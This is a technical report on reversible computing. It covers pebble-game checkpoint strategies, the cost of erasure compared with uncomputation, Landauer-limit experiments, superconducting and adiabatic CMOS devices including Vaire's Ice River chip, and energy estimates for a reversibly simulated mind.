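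Bennett's method does the same on a larger scale. *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation* describes how the machine divides the computation in half and works in three stages. It computes a checkpoint at the midpoint, uses that to compute one at the end, and then runs the first half backward to remove the midpoint checkpoint. Each stage is the same problem at half the length, so the machine can divide it in half again. Each of the last two stages begins with one checkpoint already in use, which leaves S − 1 of the S checkpoints for the stage itself. S checkpoints therefore reach twice as far as S − 1. One checkpoint covers one segment, so S checkpoints cover 2^(S−1). Knill proves that no strategy can go further and still finish with only the output checkpoint.

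In Bennett's method, each added checkpoint doubles the possible length of a run and triples the work, since a run consists of three runs of half the length. Knill's best strategies are slightly more efficient because they use a spare checkpoint in the first stage. With seven checkpoints, they cross 64 segments in 531 moves, compared with 729 for Bennett's method. An eighth checkpoint reduces Knill's total to 369.

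Dividing the computation into more than two pieces at each level uses more memory but saves a great deal of work. In Thumann and Soloveichik's general formula, a machine that uses k pieces at each of h levels covers k^h segments in (2k − 1)^h moves, with h(k − 1) + 1 checkpoints. The table applies the formula to a computation of about a trillion segments (a new calculation).

| Pieces per level | Levels | Checkpoints | Moves per segment |
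|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40 | 41 | 11 million |
| 10 | 12 | 109 | 2,200 |
| 100 | 6 | 595 | 62 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 3,997 | 16 |
| 1,000,000 | 2 | 2 million | 4 |
| 1 trillion | 1 | 1 trillion | 2 |

A few hundred checkpoints are enough to avoid most of the extra work. But even 62 moves per segment use a lot of energy if the machine has a deadline. That is 31 times as many moves as in the last row, and each move would have to be 31 times faster to finish a serial computation in the same time, so the total energy loss would be nearly a thousand times greater.

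*Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) gives the general trade-off. If an ordinary program takes time T and memory M, Bennett's method takes time proportional to T^(1+ε) and memory proportional to M log T. The number ε can be as close to zero as desired, but the constant factor in the memory grows as ε shrinks. *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* (Li, Tromp and Vitányi, 1998) shows that no other pebble strategy simulates more steps with the same memory. A method outside the pebble game needs only a constant factor more memory than the original program, but it can take exponentially long. Condon and colleagues note that nobody knows whether a reversible machine can match both the time and the memory of an ordinary one to within constant factors. A match is impossible for machines that can also consult a certain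 black box, but that result doesn't settle the question for machines without it.

### When erasing is cheaper

Earlier studies of the pebble game usually counted only the energy dissipated by erasures. But reversible moves also dissipate energy when made in finite time, so a machine may save energy by erasing a checkpoint that would take many moves to uncompute, an approach called semi-reversible computing. Thumann and Soloveichik add erasure to the game as a third kind of move, which can remove any checkpoint except the last, whether or not the one before it is present. They assign 1 unit of energy to a reversible move and λ units to an erasure, then look for the schedule that uses the least energy.

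They prove that repeating the same block of moves, with a limited adjustment at the ends, uses the least energy for a long computation. In each block, the machine keeps one checkpoint at the starting point and uses the others to advance several segments, reversibly clearing the intermediate checkpoints as it goes. It then erases the starting checkpoint and begins the next block from the checkpoint it has reached. The table shows the options for a machine with four checkpoints when an erasure uses eight times as much energy as a move.

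| Segments per block | Reversible moves | Erasure | Total per block | Total per segment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| 2 | 3 | 8 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 8 | 13 | 4.33 |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | 17 | 4.25 |

The longest block is the most efficient, using 17 units for four segments, compared with 36 if the machine erases a checkpoint after every segment. The 17 units apply to each block of a long run, but a computation of only four segments could use all four checkpoints to finish in seven reversible moves without erasing anything.

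With three free checkpoints, the machine can't go further than four segments without erasing. If λ were between 1 and 7, blocks of three segments would use the least energy. If λ were below 1, the machine should erase every old checkpoint immediately, and extra memory would save no energy.

Avoiding erasure as far as possible can use more energy than not trying to avoid it at all. With eight checkpoints and λ = 5, erasing every time uses 6 units per segment, and the schedule with the fewest erasures uses 8.4. The best schedule, with blocks of seven segments, uses 2.6. If λ rises to 50, erasing every time uses 51 units, the fewest erasures 9.1, and the best schedule 5.6, with blocks of 22 segments. (These totals are new calculations from Knill's table of moves.)

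The value of λ depends on the hardware and the clock. For a checkpoint of m bits,

λ = (m kT ln 2 + mα/τ) / (β/τ).

Slowing the clock brings the energy of a reversible move towards zero, but the energy of an erasure never falls below the Landauer limit. A slow machine should therefore uncompute more and erase less. At high speed or very low temperature, λ approaches mα/β, a ratio that depends on the device. If the ratio is below 1, a fast enough machine uses the least energy by erasing everything. If it is 1 or more, an erasure never uses less energy than a single reversible move, though it can use less than a long series of them.

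Even with unlimited time, a machine with limited memory cannot reduce its energy loss to zero for a computation that continues indefinitely. If it can store S checkpoints, it must erase at least one every 2^(S−2) segments. With 12 checkpoints, the minimum loss per segment averages 1/1024 of the Landauer energy for erasing one checkpoint. A mind simulated this way would therefore need a minimum energy per mind-second, which each added checkpoint would halve.

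Thumann and Soloveichik assume that checkpoints contain random data and that the reset circuit ignores any information related to that data. A reset designed for a particular program could use less energy. On the other hand, they leave out the energy needed to move data around, run the clock and store the checkpoints.

### Errors set a floor

A fault puts the machine in a state that doesn't follow from its program and input. Uncomputation can't remove the error, because running the program backward from a wrong state doesn't lead back to the start. The machine has to detect and correct the fault, which leaves a record of the error. That record is as random as Bennett's tape of coin tosses, so erasing it takes the full energy set by Landauer's limit.

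The error rate therefore sets a minimum energy. If one operation in a million fails at random, Earley's formula for the entropy of errors gives about 21 bits per error for when the fault happened, plus more for what kind of fault it was. The 21 bits average out to about 2 × 10^-5 bits per operation (calculated for this report). That is tiny compared with erasing a bit at every step, but slowing each operation down does not reduce it.

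Running slowly can even make matters worse. Some faults occur at a steady rate per second whether or not the machine is doing anything, so a slower operation has more time to go wrong. Leakage works the same way in electronic circuits, where current trickling through switches that are off wastes energy and can eventually corrupt a stored bit. Suppose these background losses cost γ joules per second for each part. In a simple model (not one of Earley's), each operation then uses

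β/τ + γτ,

which is lowest when τ = √(β/γ). The minimum is 2√(βγ), and a machine slower than this uses more energy per operation. To halve the minimum without changing β, engineers would have to reduce the background losses to a quarter.

Earley distinguishes between external and internal noise. Outside disturbances arrive through the surface, so their rate grows no faster than the machine's ability to shed heat. Internal faults, such as damage from radioactive decay, happen throughout the volume, so a large enough machine would need all its power for repairs, and its total speed would again be limited by its area. Earley expects reversible machines to have fewer internal faults than ordinary ones because they release less heat and can run colder. A Brownian computer tolerates backward steps, which could be fatal errors in an ordinary computer. However, each extra move risks other mistakes,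 as with Bennett's copying enzyme.

A quantum computer can suppress some errors by checking its state very often. Over short intervals, the chance of an error grows with the square of the time since the last check. Checking ten times as often therefore makes an error between checks a hundred times less likely and reduces errors per second by a factor of ten. This is the quantum Zeno effect. However, each check is a physical change, and quantum mechanics limits how many changes a machine can make in a second.

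### The energy a machine must contain

That speed limit is named after the physicists Norman Margolus and Lev Levitin. In the form Earley uses, a system with energy E can change from one distinct state to another at most E/h times a second, where h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds. (Other versions have a larger constant.) The limit on the total rate is the same whether one system has all the energy or many parts working at once share it. If all the energy in a kilogram of matter could be used, including the energy of its mass, the limit would be 1.36 × 10^50 changes a second.

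E is the energy the machine contains, and changing state does not use it up. A machine that changed state 10^17 times a second would need to contain at least 6.6 × 10^-17 joules and could reuse that energy indefinitely. The mind imagined earlier would need at least 2.9 × 10^-4 joules of fresh energy every second to erase 10^17 bits. The Margolus-Levitin limit therefore restricts how fast a mind could run on a given amount of matter, but not how many mind-seconds a supply of energy could sustain.

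## Energy measured in laboratory devices and chips

Landauer published his minimum in 1961, and Bérut and colleagues reported the first direct test in 2012. The experiment requires moving a single particle so gently that much larger losses don't obscure the 2.9 × 10^-21 joules being measured. Other groups have since tested different kinds of memory, but all of these experiments measure erasure. Engineers have used superconducting circuits and ordinary silicon to test whether a machine that avoids erasure can use less energy.

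### Erasing a single bit

Bérut and colleagues used a glass bead two micrometres across in water at room temperature. A laser switched rapidly between two nearby points, which gave the bead two resting places with a barrier between them, so its position could store one bit. To erase the bit, they dimmed the laser to lower the barrier, moved the water past the bead to push it to one side, and then raised the barrier again. They tracked the bead throughout and calculated the heat from its movements. Quick erasures released more than kT ln 2. As the experimenters lengthened the process to tens of seconds, the average heat fell towards kT ln 2 and levelled off there.

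The Landauer limit applies only to the average heat released over many runs. The bead is so small that random collisions with water molecules sometimes push it in the right direction, and those runs can release less heat than the limit. Other runs release more, and nobody can choose the low-heat runs in advance.

In 2014, Jun and colleagues made a more precise test with fluorescent particles 200 nanometres across. A camera located the particle, and electrodes pushed it with the force it would have felt in a double well at that position. Repeating this many times a second created wells that existed only in the control program, so the experimenters could choose their shape exactly. The work they measured agreed with Landauer's figure. In a control experiment, the wells moved in a similar way but left both values of the bit possible, and this took almost no net work. This shows that the work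 in the main experiment went into reducing two possible values to one, rather than simply into moving the particle.

Hong and colleagues (2016) tested magnets, which already store data in hard disks, instead of floating particles. They used arrays of nickel-iron magnets less than 100 nanometres across, each of which could point in either of two directions. One magnetic field removed the barrier between the two directions, and a second pushed all the magnets towards the same one. They measured the magnetization from its effect on reflected light and plotted it against the applied field. Over a full cycle, the plot forms a closed loop whose area gives the energy lost. The loss matched the Landauer limit to within two standard deviations. Two years later, Gaudenzi and colleagues extended the test to a quantum system, a crystal of molecules that each act as a tiny magnet.

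These experiments support the limit for erasure in quite different materials, but their figures include only the heat from the memory itself. The lasers, cameras and electromagnets that controlled it used vastly more energy, so none of these devices is an efficient computer memory.

In September 2026, researchers at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem described a memory bit made of a single vortex, a tiny whirlpool of current in a superconductor. Amir (2026), in *Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics*, puts the energy for flipping it at an estimated five times the limit at −269 °C (about 4 kelvin). The estimate comes from simulations, and one referee opposed the paper's publication, so it is weaker evidence than the results for beads and nanomagnets.

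### Moving bits for less than the cost of erasing them

A circuit that only passes bits along a line loses no information, so Landauer's principle sets no minimum on the energy it dissipates. Tolpygo, Golden and Semenov (2025), in *Demonstration of Superconductor Shift Registers with Energy Dissipation Below Landauer's Thermodynamic Limit*, tested such a circuit, a ring of 256 Josephson junctions, at 4.2 kelvin. A Josephson junction is a thin barrier between two superconductors, which a current can cross without resistance. The bits were vortices, each carrying the same magnetic flux, Φ₀ = 2.07 × 10^-15 webers. A small device on the ring injected the vortices one at a time, and a steady current pushed them round.

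The energy follows from the current. When a current I drives one vortex once round the ring, it does an amount of work IΦ₀. The vortex passes N junctions on the way, so each step from one junction to the next uses

E = IΦ₀/N.

For this ring, E is below the Landauer cost as long as the total current is below about 5 microamperes, or 20 billionths of an ampere per junction.

Small irregularities in the ring hold the vortices in place until the current is strong enough to free them. A single vortex needed more than 5 microamperes. With ten or more in the ring, a smaller current was enough, probably because vortices repel each other and so push one another past the irregularities. The experimenters could then increase the current until each vortex circled the ring in 0.7 nanoseconds, or about 1.4 billion times a second, before the energy per step reached the Landauer limit. At that point, the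 vortices were moving at about 70 percent of the highest speed the ring allows.

The result depends partly on using a single step as the unit. Each step covers 50 micrometres, but a vortex is about 120 micrometres in size, so one step doesn't move a bit clear of its old position. A full lap at the fastest speed below the limit uses 256 times the Landauer energy for each vortex (a new calculation). The measurement also covers only the power lost in the ring, not in the resistors that feed it current or the refrigerator that keeps it cold. Even so, a real circuit moved information at gigahertz speeds with very little loss, and the loss per step falls further if the vortices move more slowly.

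Tolpygo and colleagues also built a ring that included 130 nSQUIDs, devices intended for reversible logic. An nSQUID has two Josephson junctions in a loop, and its energy can change smoothly from one low point to two, which stand for 0 and 1. A small current through the loop selects between them. This ring needed at least 16 times the Landauer limit in energy per shift. The researchers suspect that the vortices sped up in the plain sections and slowed down in the nSQUID sections, with energy barriers where the two met. Magnetic flux trapped in the circuit as it cooled also seems to have held the vortices back.

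Computing requires shifting bits, but a shift moves every bit in the same way regardless of the other bits' values. Logic requires one bit to affect another. In a Toffoli gate, for example, the first two bits determine whether the third flips. In the planned circuits, the nSQUIDs would hold the data, and the vortices would mainly act as a clock that controls when each nSQUID switches. The ring that stayed below the Landauer limit therefore tested the clock line, while the parts meant for logic were in the ring that did not stay below it. Tolpygo and colleagues plan to use both results to design logic cells.

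### Superconducting gates and refrigeration

Another superconducting device, the adiabatic quantum flux parametron, already works as a logic gate. At first, its energy has a single low point. A slowly rising current splits that point into two, while a weak input signal tips the device towards one or the other. When the current falls, the two low points merge and the device is ready for the next input. Because these changes are gradual, the device never drops suddenly from a high energy to a low one.

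In a 2013 paper that Tolpygo and colleagues cite, Takeuchi, Yamanashi and Yoshikawa reported a measured loss of about 10^-20 joules for this kind of logic. The devices work at around 4.2 kelvin, and the loss was about 250 times the Landauer limit at that temperature (calculated for this report). The limit is much higher at room temperature, where the same loss would be only about 3.5 times the limit.

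The same researchers demonstrated a reversible gate built from these devices in 2014. It has three inputs and three outputs. Each output is the majority value of the inputs after one input is flipped, with a different input flipped for each output. Inputs of 1, 0 and 0 give outputs of 0, 1 and 1, and feeding those outputs back in gives 1, 0 and 0. If the third input is fixed at 1, the third output is the AND of the other two inputs. The experiment showed that the gate could run in both directions, but its energy use was only estimated, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone has performed reversible logic using less energy than the Landauer limit.

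Cold devices also need a refrigerator. As the first section showed, even a perfect refrigerator uses enough energy to cancel the saving from the lower Landauer limit. A device that uses five times the Landauer limit at 4.2 kelvin therefore uses at least five times the room-temperature limit once refrigeration is included.

Real refrigerators need several times more work than a perfect one. Suppose, for illustration, that one uses 1,000 joules to remove each joule of heat, instead of the ideal 70. With refrigeration included, each multiple of the Landauer limit at 4.2 kelvin then becomes 14 multiples of the room-temperature limit, so the vortex bit goes from 5 multiples to about 70 and the flux parametron from 250 to about 3,500. Amir notes that refrigeration greatly reduces the vortex bit's claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. Under the same assumption, the advantage falls to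 about a thousandfold.

### Why a slow ramp saves energy in silicon

Silicon chips don't need deep cooling. They use a technology called CMOS, in which transistors connect each wire to either a power supply or ground. The wire's voltage represents the bit. Raising the voltage requires adding charge to the wire and to the transistors it controls. Together these act as a capacitor with capacitance C, so they need a charge of CV to reach a voltage V.

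An ordinary chip connects the wire directly to a supply held at V. The supply delivers a charge CV at voltage V, which takes CV² of energy. The charged wire stores only ½CV², and the other ½CV² turns into heat in the transistor. A transistor that conducts better produces the same heat, because the current is larger but lasts for less time. When the bit goes back to 0, the chip connects the wire to ground and loses the stored ½CV² as well.

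The waste comes from the voltage across the transistor, which starts at the full V. Adiabatic switching keeps it small by raising the supply gradually, so that the wire's voltage follows close behind. If the supply takes a time t to rise from 0 to V, it delivers the charge CV as a nearly constant current of CV/t. A current I through a resistance R produces heat at a rate of I²R, so the total loss is

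(CV/t)² × R × t = (RC/t)CV².

This holds when t is much longer than RC, the time the wire takes to respond. When the supply voltage ramps down, the charge flows back into the supply with an equally small loss. With t at 100 times RC, each ramp loses 1 percent of CV², compared with 50 percent for an abrupt switch. Doubling the ramp time halves the loss, as the general relation between energy and speed predicts.

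Practical circuits lose more than this. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, adds two terms to the formula. One is a fixed loss from parts of the circuit where the voltage still jumps, and the other is leakage, which grows as the ramp gets longer. Slowing an adiabatic circuit down can lower its energy figure, so the figure means little unless the speed is also given.

The formula also shows why silicon circuits gain from reversible logic even though they operate far above the Landauer limit. To recover the charge on a wire, the circuit has to connect the wire to a supply that is already at the same voltage and then ramp that supply down. It can do this only if something else in the circuit still determines whether the wire holds 0 or 1. Without that information, the circuit has to force the wire to a fixed voltage, and the stored energy turns into heat. Thornton points out that erasing a bit in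 an adiabatic circuit therefore wastes energy on the scale of CV², which in CMOS is about a million times kT ln 2.

This makes λ, the ratio defined in the previous section of the energy of an erasure to that of a reversible move, large for silicon. Switching abruptly loses ½CV², which is t/(2RC) times the loss from a slow ramp of duration t, or 50 times when t is 100 RC (calculated for this report).

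### From the first test chips to Ice River

In 1984, a group that advises the US government recommended using reversible logic to reduce chips' energy use. According to DeBenedictis (2026), in *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, the US defence research agency DARPA then funded a test chip, and about a dozen research programmes have now built chips with adiabatic CMOS circuits. Many worked as expected, but none led to a commercially useful design. Michael Frank worked on several such systems at MIT in the 1990s.

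Many circuits from this period were only partly adiabatic, because some transistors still switched with a voltage across them. Frank later worked at Sandia on a fully adiabatic style called two-level adiabatic logic, or 2LAL. In fully adiabatic designs, a transistor must not turn on while there is a voltage across it, and must not turn off while current is flowing through it.

In a shift register, each stage controls the ramp that charges the next, so the bit appears in the next stage while the first still holds it. The new copy then controls the ramp that recovers the charge from the first stage. The circuit thus uncomputes a single bit by using a copy of it. This sequence requires several supply ramps, known as power clocks, that rise and fall in turn. The 2LAL results in Sandia News' *Stretching the thermodynamic limits of HPC efficiency* come from circuit simulations, which don't include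 everything that might go wrong in a physical chip.

The recovered energy also has to be stored between cycles, usually in a resonator. The simplest resonator passes energy back and forth between an inductor, which stores it in a magnetic field, and a capacitor, which here is the circuit itself. Most earlier test chips used external inductors.

The London company Vaire Computing put the resonator and the logic on one chip. Hannah Earley, whose work on the limits of reversible computers is covered in the previous section, founded the company with Rodolfo Rosini in 2021, and Frank has since joined. Its first test chip, Ice River, uses a 22-nanometre CMOS process. According to Clarke's *Vaire tips 'reversible computing' circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, the engineers spent most of their effort on the resonator and limited the logic to simple shift registers and adders. Before the chip arrived,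 their simulations predicted that it would recycle half its energy.

Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy* reports that Vaire's chip, tested in August 2025, used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports recovery factors of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder, at 500 megahertz. It dates the announcement to March 2025, which can't be right if the test took place in August. Vaire presented the results on 9 September in a talk at the AI Infra Summit, *Introduction to Near-Zero Energy Computing* (2025).

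A recovery factor above 1 may sound as if the chip returned more energy than it received. Quantum Zeitgeist does describe it this way, stating that the capacitor array can reclaim 1.77 times the energy a conventional circuit would lose. That would be impossible. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines the factor as

recovery factor = energy used by the logic / energy lost per cycle.

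An ordinary chip loses all the energy it uses in each cycle, so its factor is 1. The share of energy recovered is 1 − 1/factor. For the adder this is 1 − 1/1.41, or 29 percent, which agrees with the figure in Science News. For the capacitor array it is about 44 percent. The simulated 50 percent would be a factor of 2, so the chip did slightly worse than expected. (Quantum Zeitgeist claims at one point that it beat the simulation, and at another that it fell short.)

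The evidence for these figures comes from Vaire itself. Its white paper defines the recovery factor but contains no data from Ice River. In May 2025, Kahn (2025) wrote in *Fortune* that nobody had independently verified Vaire's early tests of its components, and no outside measurement of the finished chip seems to have appeared since. Two engineers outside the company, Aatmesh Shrivastava and Erik DeBenedictis, commented favourably in *Science News*, but neither is described as having tested the chip. DeBenedictis thought Vaire was "much closer" than anyone before it to a useful reversible chip.

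It is also unclear how good a conventional adder Vaire used for comparison. Science News mentions a regular chip, while Quantum Zeitgeist describes a comparison of the resonator with a standard square-wave driver. If the second account is right, the 29 percent shows how much the resonator helps a circuit designed for it, and the best ordinary adder might still use less energy. Most adiabatic designs need a second wire for every signal, which roughly doubles the number of transistors. Earley told Clarke that the second chip would aim for competitive power, performance and area, not just energy recovery.

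Still, a result of this size is plausible, and it would be an advance on chips that needed an outside resonator. But it is very far from Vaire's goal of an AI processor approaching 4,000 times the energy efficiency of present technology (eeNews Europe, *Vaire co-founders discuss adiabatic reversible computing*). Vaire expects AI to suit reversible chips because many AI calculations can run in parallel on a larger number of slower chips (Quanta Magazine, 2025). Shrivastava points out that the extra chips add to the cost.

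### What still limits reversible chips

DeBenedictis thinks earlier projects failed to scale up mainly because of their inductors. A reversible chip draws less power from the wall, but the energy moving in and out of its circuits is about the same as in an ordinary chip. A processor that normally uses a kilowatt would need inductors to store and return energy at about that rate, billions of times a second, while losing very little.

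Engineers describe an inductor's losses by its quality factor, Q. A resonator loses about 2π/Q of its stored energy each cycle, so even with perfect logic, the recovery factor can't be much higher than Q/2π. A Q of 20 would limit it to about 3. Reaching 4,000 through energy recovery alone would take a Q of about 25,000 (new calculations).

DeBenedictis proposes superconducting kinetic inductors, which store energy in the motion of electrons instead of in a magnetic field. They take up less space, and designers can pack them closely without their fields interfering. He calculates that a single layer would be enough for an existing 4-by-4-millimetre chip that controls quantum computers at 4 kelvin. The chip uses at most 165 milliwatts, and a layer of that size could handle about 425 milliwatts at 1 gigahertz. A high-end AI accelerator would need hundreds of layers. These figures are calculated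 from published properties of the materials, and nobody has yet built the combined device. Most proposed uses are for circuits that have to be cold anyway, so they already have a refrigerator.

He also complains that each newly funded project builds a working test chip, accepts the known problems as risks, and stops before solving the one that prevents a larger chip. By that standard, Ice River's small logic circuits matter less than whether Vaire can make its resonator work for a full processor.

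Design tools are another obstacle. Ordinary chips have billions of transistors, which engineers arrange with software developed over decades. Thornton quotes a 2019 survey that found most adiabatic circuits were still full custom designs. Some programs can convert ordinary logic into reversible logic, but most are designed to reduce the number of gates or to produce circuits for quantum computers, and a circuit optimized for either goal can still waste energy when built in silicon.

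Thornton's program, RENESIS, converts an ordinary circuit design into a reversible adiabatic one, choosing between alternatives by the energy each would use. It checks that every change preserves the circuit's function. On 20 circuits not used in its development, optional extra steps improved 15 of the 19 for which there was a comparison. In the median case, energy use fell to 91 percent of the default method's. These figures come from an energy model and exclude losses in generating the power clocks.

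Thornton also describes a disadvantage that ordinary circuits don't have. In a conventional chip, a wire uses switching energy only when its value changes. In an adiabatic chip, the power clock charges and discharges the circuit in every cycle, even if the data stays the same. Suppose a conventional wire changes in a fraction a of its cycles, and so loses a × ½CV² per cycle on average. An adiabatic wire that ramps up and down in each cycle loses 2(RC/t)CV². The adiabatic wire is better only if

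t > 4RC/a.

If a wire changes in one cycle out of ten, the ramp has to last more than 40 times RC to save any energy (a new calculation, which ignores leakage and the resonator's losses). Adiabatic chips are therefore best at repetitive work that keeps all their circuits busy. Simulating a brain in which most cells are silent most of the time might not suit them, unless the designer could turn off the power clock in the inactive parts.

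### How far each device is from the limit

At 1 volt, Thornton's figure of a million times the Landauer limit corresponds to a capacitance of about 6 femtofarads. A wire with a tenth of that capacitance would still be about 100,000 times above the limit. Slow ramps could in theory reduce the larger wire's loss per ramp to the limit, kT ln 2, if each ramp lasted about 2 million times RC. If RC were 5 picoseconds, each ramp would take 10 microseconds, or 5,000 times as long as a full cycle of Ice River's 500-megahertz data clock (new calculations). Leakage and the fixed residue would probably dominate the loss well before ramps became that slow.

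The hypothetical mind in the first section erases 10^17 bits a second, which takes at least 0.29 milliwatts. If each bit took one switch at a million times the Landauer limit, the mind would need 290 watts. Ice River's recovery factor of 1.41 would reduce this to about 200 watts, still ten times what a brain uses. A recovery factor of 4,000 would reduce the 290 watts to 0.07. These figures include only the switches, and a real machine would also use energy for memory and moving data.

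The table compares the devices in multiples of the Landauer limit. The third column uses the limit at each device's own temperature. The fourth uses the limit at 300 kelvin and includes the energy used by a refrigerator that needs 1,000 joules for each joule of heat it removes from the cold devices. Vaire has published only the ratio for Ice River, so the figure in the table assumes that its adder would otherwise have used a million times the Landauer limit per switch.

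| Device and operation | Conditions | Multiple at own temperature | Multiple at 300 K, with cooling | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bead in a laser trap, erasure (2012) | Room temperature, tens of seconds | About 1 | About 1 | Measured |
| Particle in a feedback trap, erasure (2014) | Room temperature, slow | About 1 | About 1 | Measured |
| Nanomagnets, erasure (2016) | Room temperature, slow | About 1 | About 1 | Measured |
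| Vortex memory, one flip (2026) | About 4 K | About 5 | About 70 | Estimated from simulation |
| Plain superconducting ring, shift by one junction (2025) | 4.2 K, up to 1.4 GHz | Below 1 | Below 14 | Measured |
| Ring with nSQUIDs, shift by one junction (2025) | 4.2 K | 16 or more | 220 or more | Measured |
| Flux parametron, logic operation (2013) | About 4.2 K | About 250 | About 3,500 | Measured |
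| Ice River adder, one switch (2025) | 500 MHz | About 700,000 | About 700,000 | Company's ratio, assumed starting point |
| Conventional CMOS, one switch | Room temperature | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 | General estimate |

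## Turning a mind's computation into a reversible one

Bennett's method suits a program that takes an input, runs for a while and returns an output. A mind keeps running, taking in new information and acting on it, and has no final output. In *Reversible Agents* (1992), Robin Hanson concluded that these differences add to the energy that a reversible machine must use, because the machine picks up some information that it can't uncompute later. How much this matters for a mind depends on what it discards and how fast.

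### What a running mind discards

Much of the erasing in an ordinary brain simulation would come from overwriting short-lived values. In a simple model of a nerve cell, the program multiplies the cell's voltage by 0.9 at each step and adds any signals that have arrived. With exact numbers, the program could recover the old voltage by subtracting the signals and dividing by 0.9. But a computer stores only a fixed number of digits, and the multiplication shrinks the range of possible voltages, so some different voltages round to the same value. Each step loses about log₂(1/0.9), or 0.15 bits. When the cell fires, the program resets the voltage to a fixed value and loses the rest. A reversible machine saves this information in its history and can uncompute it later, because it follows from the cell's earlier state and the signals the cell received.

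Brain cells are also noisy, and a simulation would imitate this with random numbers. If a formula generates these numbers from a short seed, the machine can recompute them and clear them, as it can with the digits of pi. If they come from a physical source, such as thermal noise in a circuit, the machine can't recompute them and can only store or erase them. Carlsmith estimates that the brain has 10^13 to 10^15 synaptic events a second. If each event used one physical random bit, the machine would have to erase up to 10^15 bits a second. A designer would therefore use the formula, unless minds turned out to need true randomness.

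Hanson illustrates sensory input with a robot in a maze that probes for walls with four rods, each of which records one bit. If the walls stay put, the robot can retrace its route and undo each measurement by probing the same wall again. A robot that went looking for food could return to its starting point knowing that it had eaten but not where. If the walls move unpredictably, some old readings no longer match them, and the robot has to store those readings or use energy to erase them. It can reduce the loss by summarizing quickly. For example, when it reaches a dead end, it can undo its measurements as it backs out and leave only a tag at the entrance. The tag takes less memory than the measurements and is likely to stay true for longer.

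In a closed simulated world, the walls could move without causing any erasure, because the machine runs the world as well as the mind and can recompute every sight and sound from the world's starting state and rules. Hanson's robot could do the same if it knew the whole maze and the exact law by which the walls moved. In a real maze, small uncertainties soon grow until the robot can no longer predict the walls. A mind that watches a real street or talks to people outside the machine likewise receives bits that nothing inside the machine determines.

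A machine with a fixed memory can store incoming bits only until the memory is full. From then on, it has to erase bits as fast as new ones arrive, whether or not the mind remembers them. A mind can also forget something without the machine erasing any bits. When a mind forgets a name, the program might only have weakened some simulated synapses, and the machine can keep a record of the change or recompute it. But if the name came from outside and the machine later discards every trace of it, the machine has to release at least the heat that Landauer's principle requires for erasing those bits.

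Output is easier to make reversible than input. Moving an arm takes energy, but copying a signal onto a blank medium erases nothing. The machine can then uncompute its own record of the message, because it can recompute the message from its earlier state. The recipient can't do this as easily, since the message is unpredictable input. If the sender still remembers what it sent, the two can exchange physical tapes and "unsend" the message. Hanson suggests that agents store their messages and reverse their computations on about the same schedule. If a message takes longer to arrive than the whole schedule lasts, one side will have to erase it. Some goals also require energy themselves. A robot that builds a bridge has to put materials into a more ordered state, and it can't recover the energy this takes without taking the bridge apart.

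### A thousand seconds of one mind

Suppose that a mind and its closed simulated world have a combined state of 10^15 bits, or 125 terabytes. On an ordinary machine, the simulation erases 10^17 bits a second, the rate assumed in the first section. Suppose also that a reversible machine needs one bit of history for each bit the ordinary machine would erase. (The whole example is a new calculation, and every input to it is an assumption.)

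In 1,000 seconds, the ordinary machine erases 10^20 bits, which takes at least 0.29 joules at 300 kelvin. The reversible machine runs forward for the same 1,000 seconds and keeps a history of 10^20 bits. It copies its new state onto 10^15 blank bits, then runs backward until the history is blank. This leaves the old state and the copy of the new one. The machine erases the old state and continues from the copy. It can't uncompute the old state because that would require the state before it, which it erased at the end of the previous period. So it erases 10^15 bits, which takes at least 2.9 microjoules, 100,000 times less than the ordinary machine's minimum. Thumann and Soloveichik proved that this pattern, a reversible block followed by one erasure, is best for long computations.

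The machine has to do twice as much computation and store a history that would fill about 600,000 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Checkpoints could shrink the history but would require more computation. Blanking enough memory for the full history takes as much energy as the ordinary machine uses in 1,000 seconds, but this happens only once. With a single set of processors, the mind would also stop for 1,000 seconds during each backward run. Hanson's design avoids the pause by using two sets of processors, one running forward while the other clears the previous period's history. One history grows as the other shrinks, so the total memory stays about the same.

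The machine can choose a longer or shorter period. The table counts only the forward run as experience.

| Length of period | History (bits) | Bits erased per mind-second | Minimum power for erasure at 300 K |
|---|---|---|---|
| No history kept | 0 | 10^17 | 0.29 milliwatts |
| 1 second | 10^17 | 10^15 | 2.9 microwatts |
| 1,000 seconds | 10^20 | 10^12 | 2.9 nanowatts |
| 1 day | 9 × 10^21 | 1.2 × 10^10 | 33 picowatts |

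Real hardware would also lose energy in the reversible steps. With one step for each bit of history, the machine makes 2 × 10^20 steps in the two runs. If each step loses 1 percent of the Landauer cost, the total loss is equivalent to erasing 2 × 10^18 bits. Erasing the old state adds almost nothing to this, and the saving falls from 100,000-fold to 50-fold. On such hardware, the steps would lose as much energy as erasing the old state with a period of only half a second, and a longer period could at most halve the total loss per second. Hanson recommends choosing the period so that the two losses are about equal. A history of 1,000 seconds makes sense only if each step loses no more than a few millionths of the Landauer cost, far less than the superconducting and silicon logic circuits in the previous section lose.

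The machine may not have to erase the full 10^15 bits of the old state, because most of a mind's long-term memories will be the same after 17 minutes. Hanson suggests compressing a state before discarding it, by comparing it with one the machine is keeping. The machine flips every bit of the old state that corresponds to a 1 in the new state, which turns every matching bit into 0. If 1 percent of the bits differ, in random places, the result contains only about 0.08 bits of information per stored bit, so compression leaves about 8 × 10^13 bits to erase.

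If the mind also receives 10 million unpredictable bits a second from outside, again an assumed figure, the machine has to keep them until it has finished running backward, because the mind's reactions depended on them. After 1,000 seconds, it has 10^10 extra bits to erase, only a hundred-thousandth of the uncompressed old state. But changing the period can't bring the long-run average below 10^7 bits erased a second, or about 3 × 10^-14 watts. At that power, a kilowatt-hour would run the mind for about 4 trillion years, compared with 400 years on the ordinary machine at the Landauer limit.

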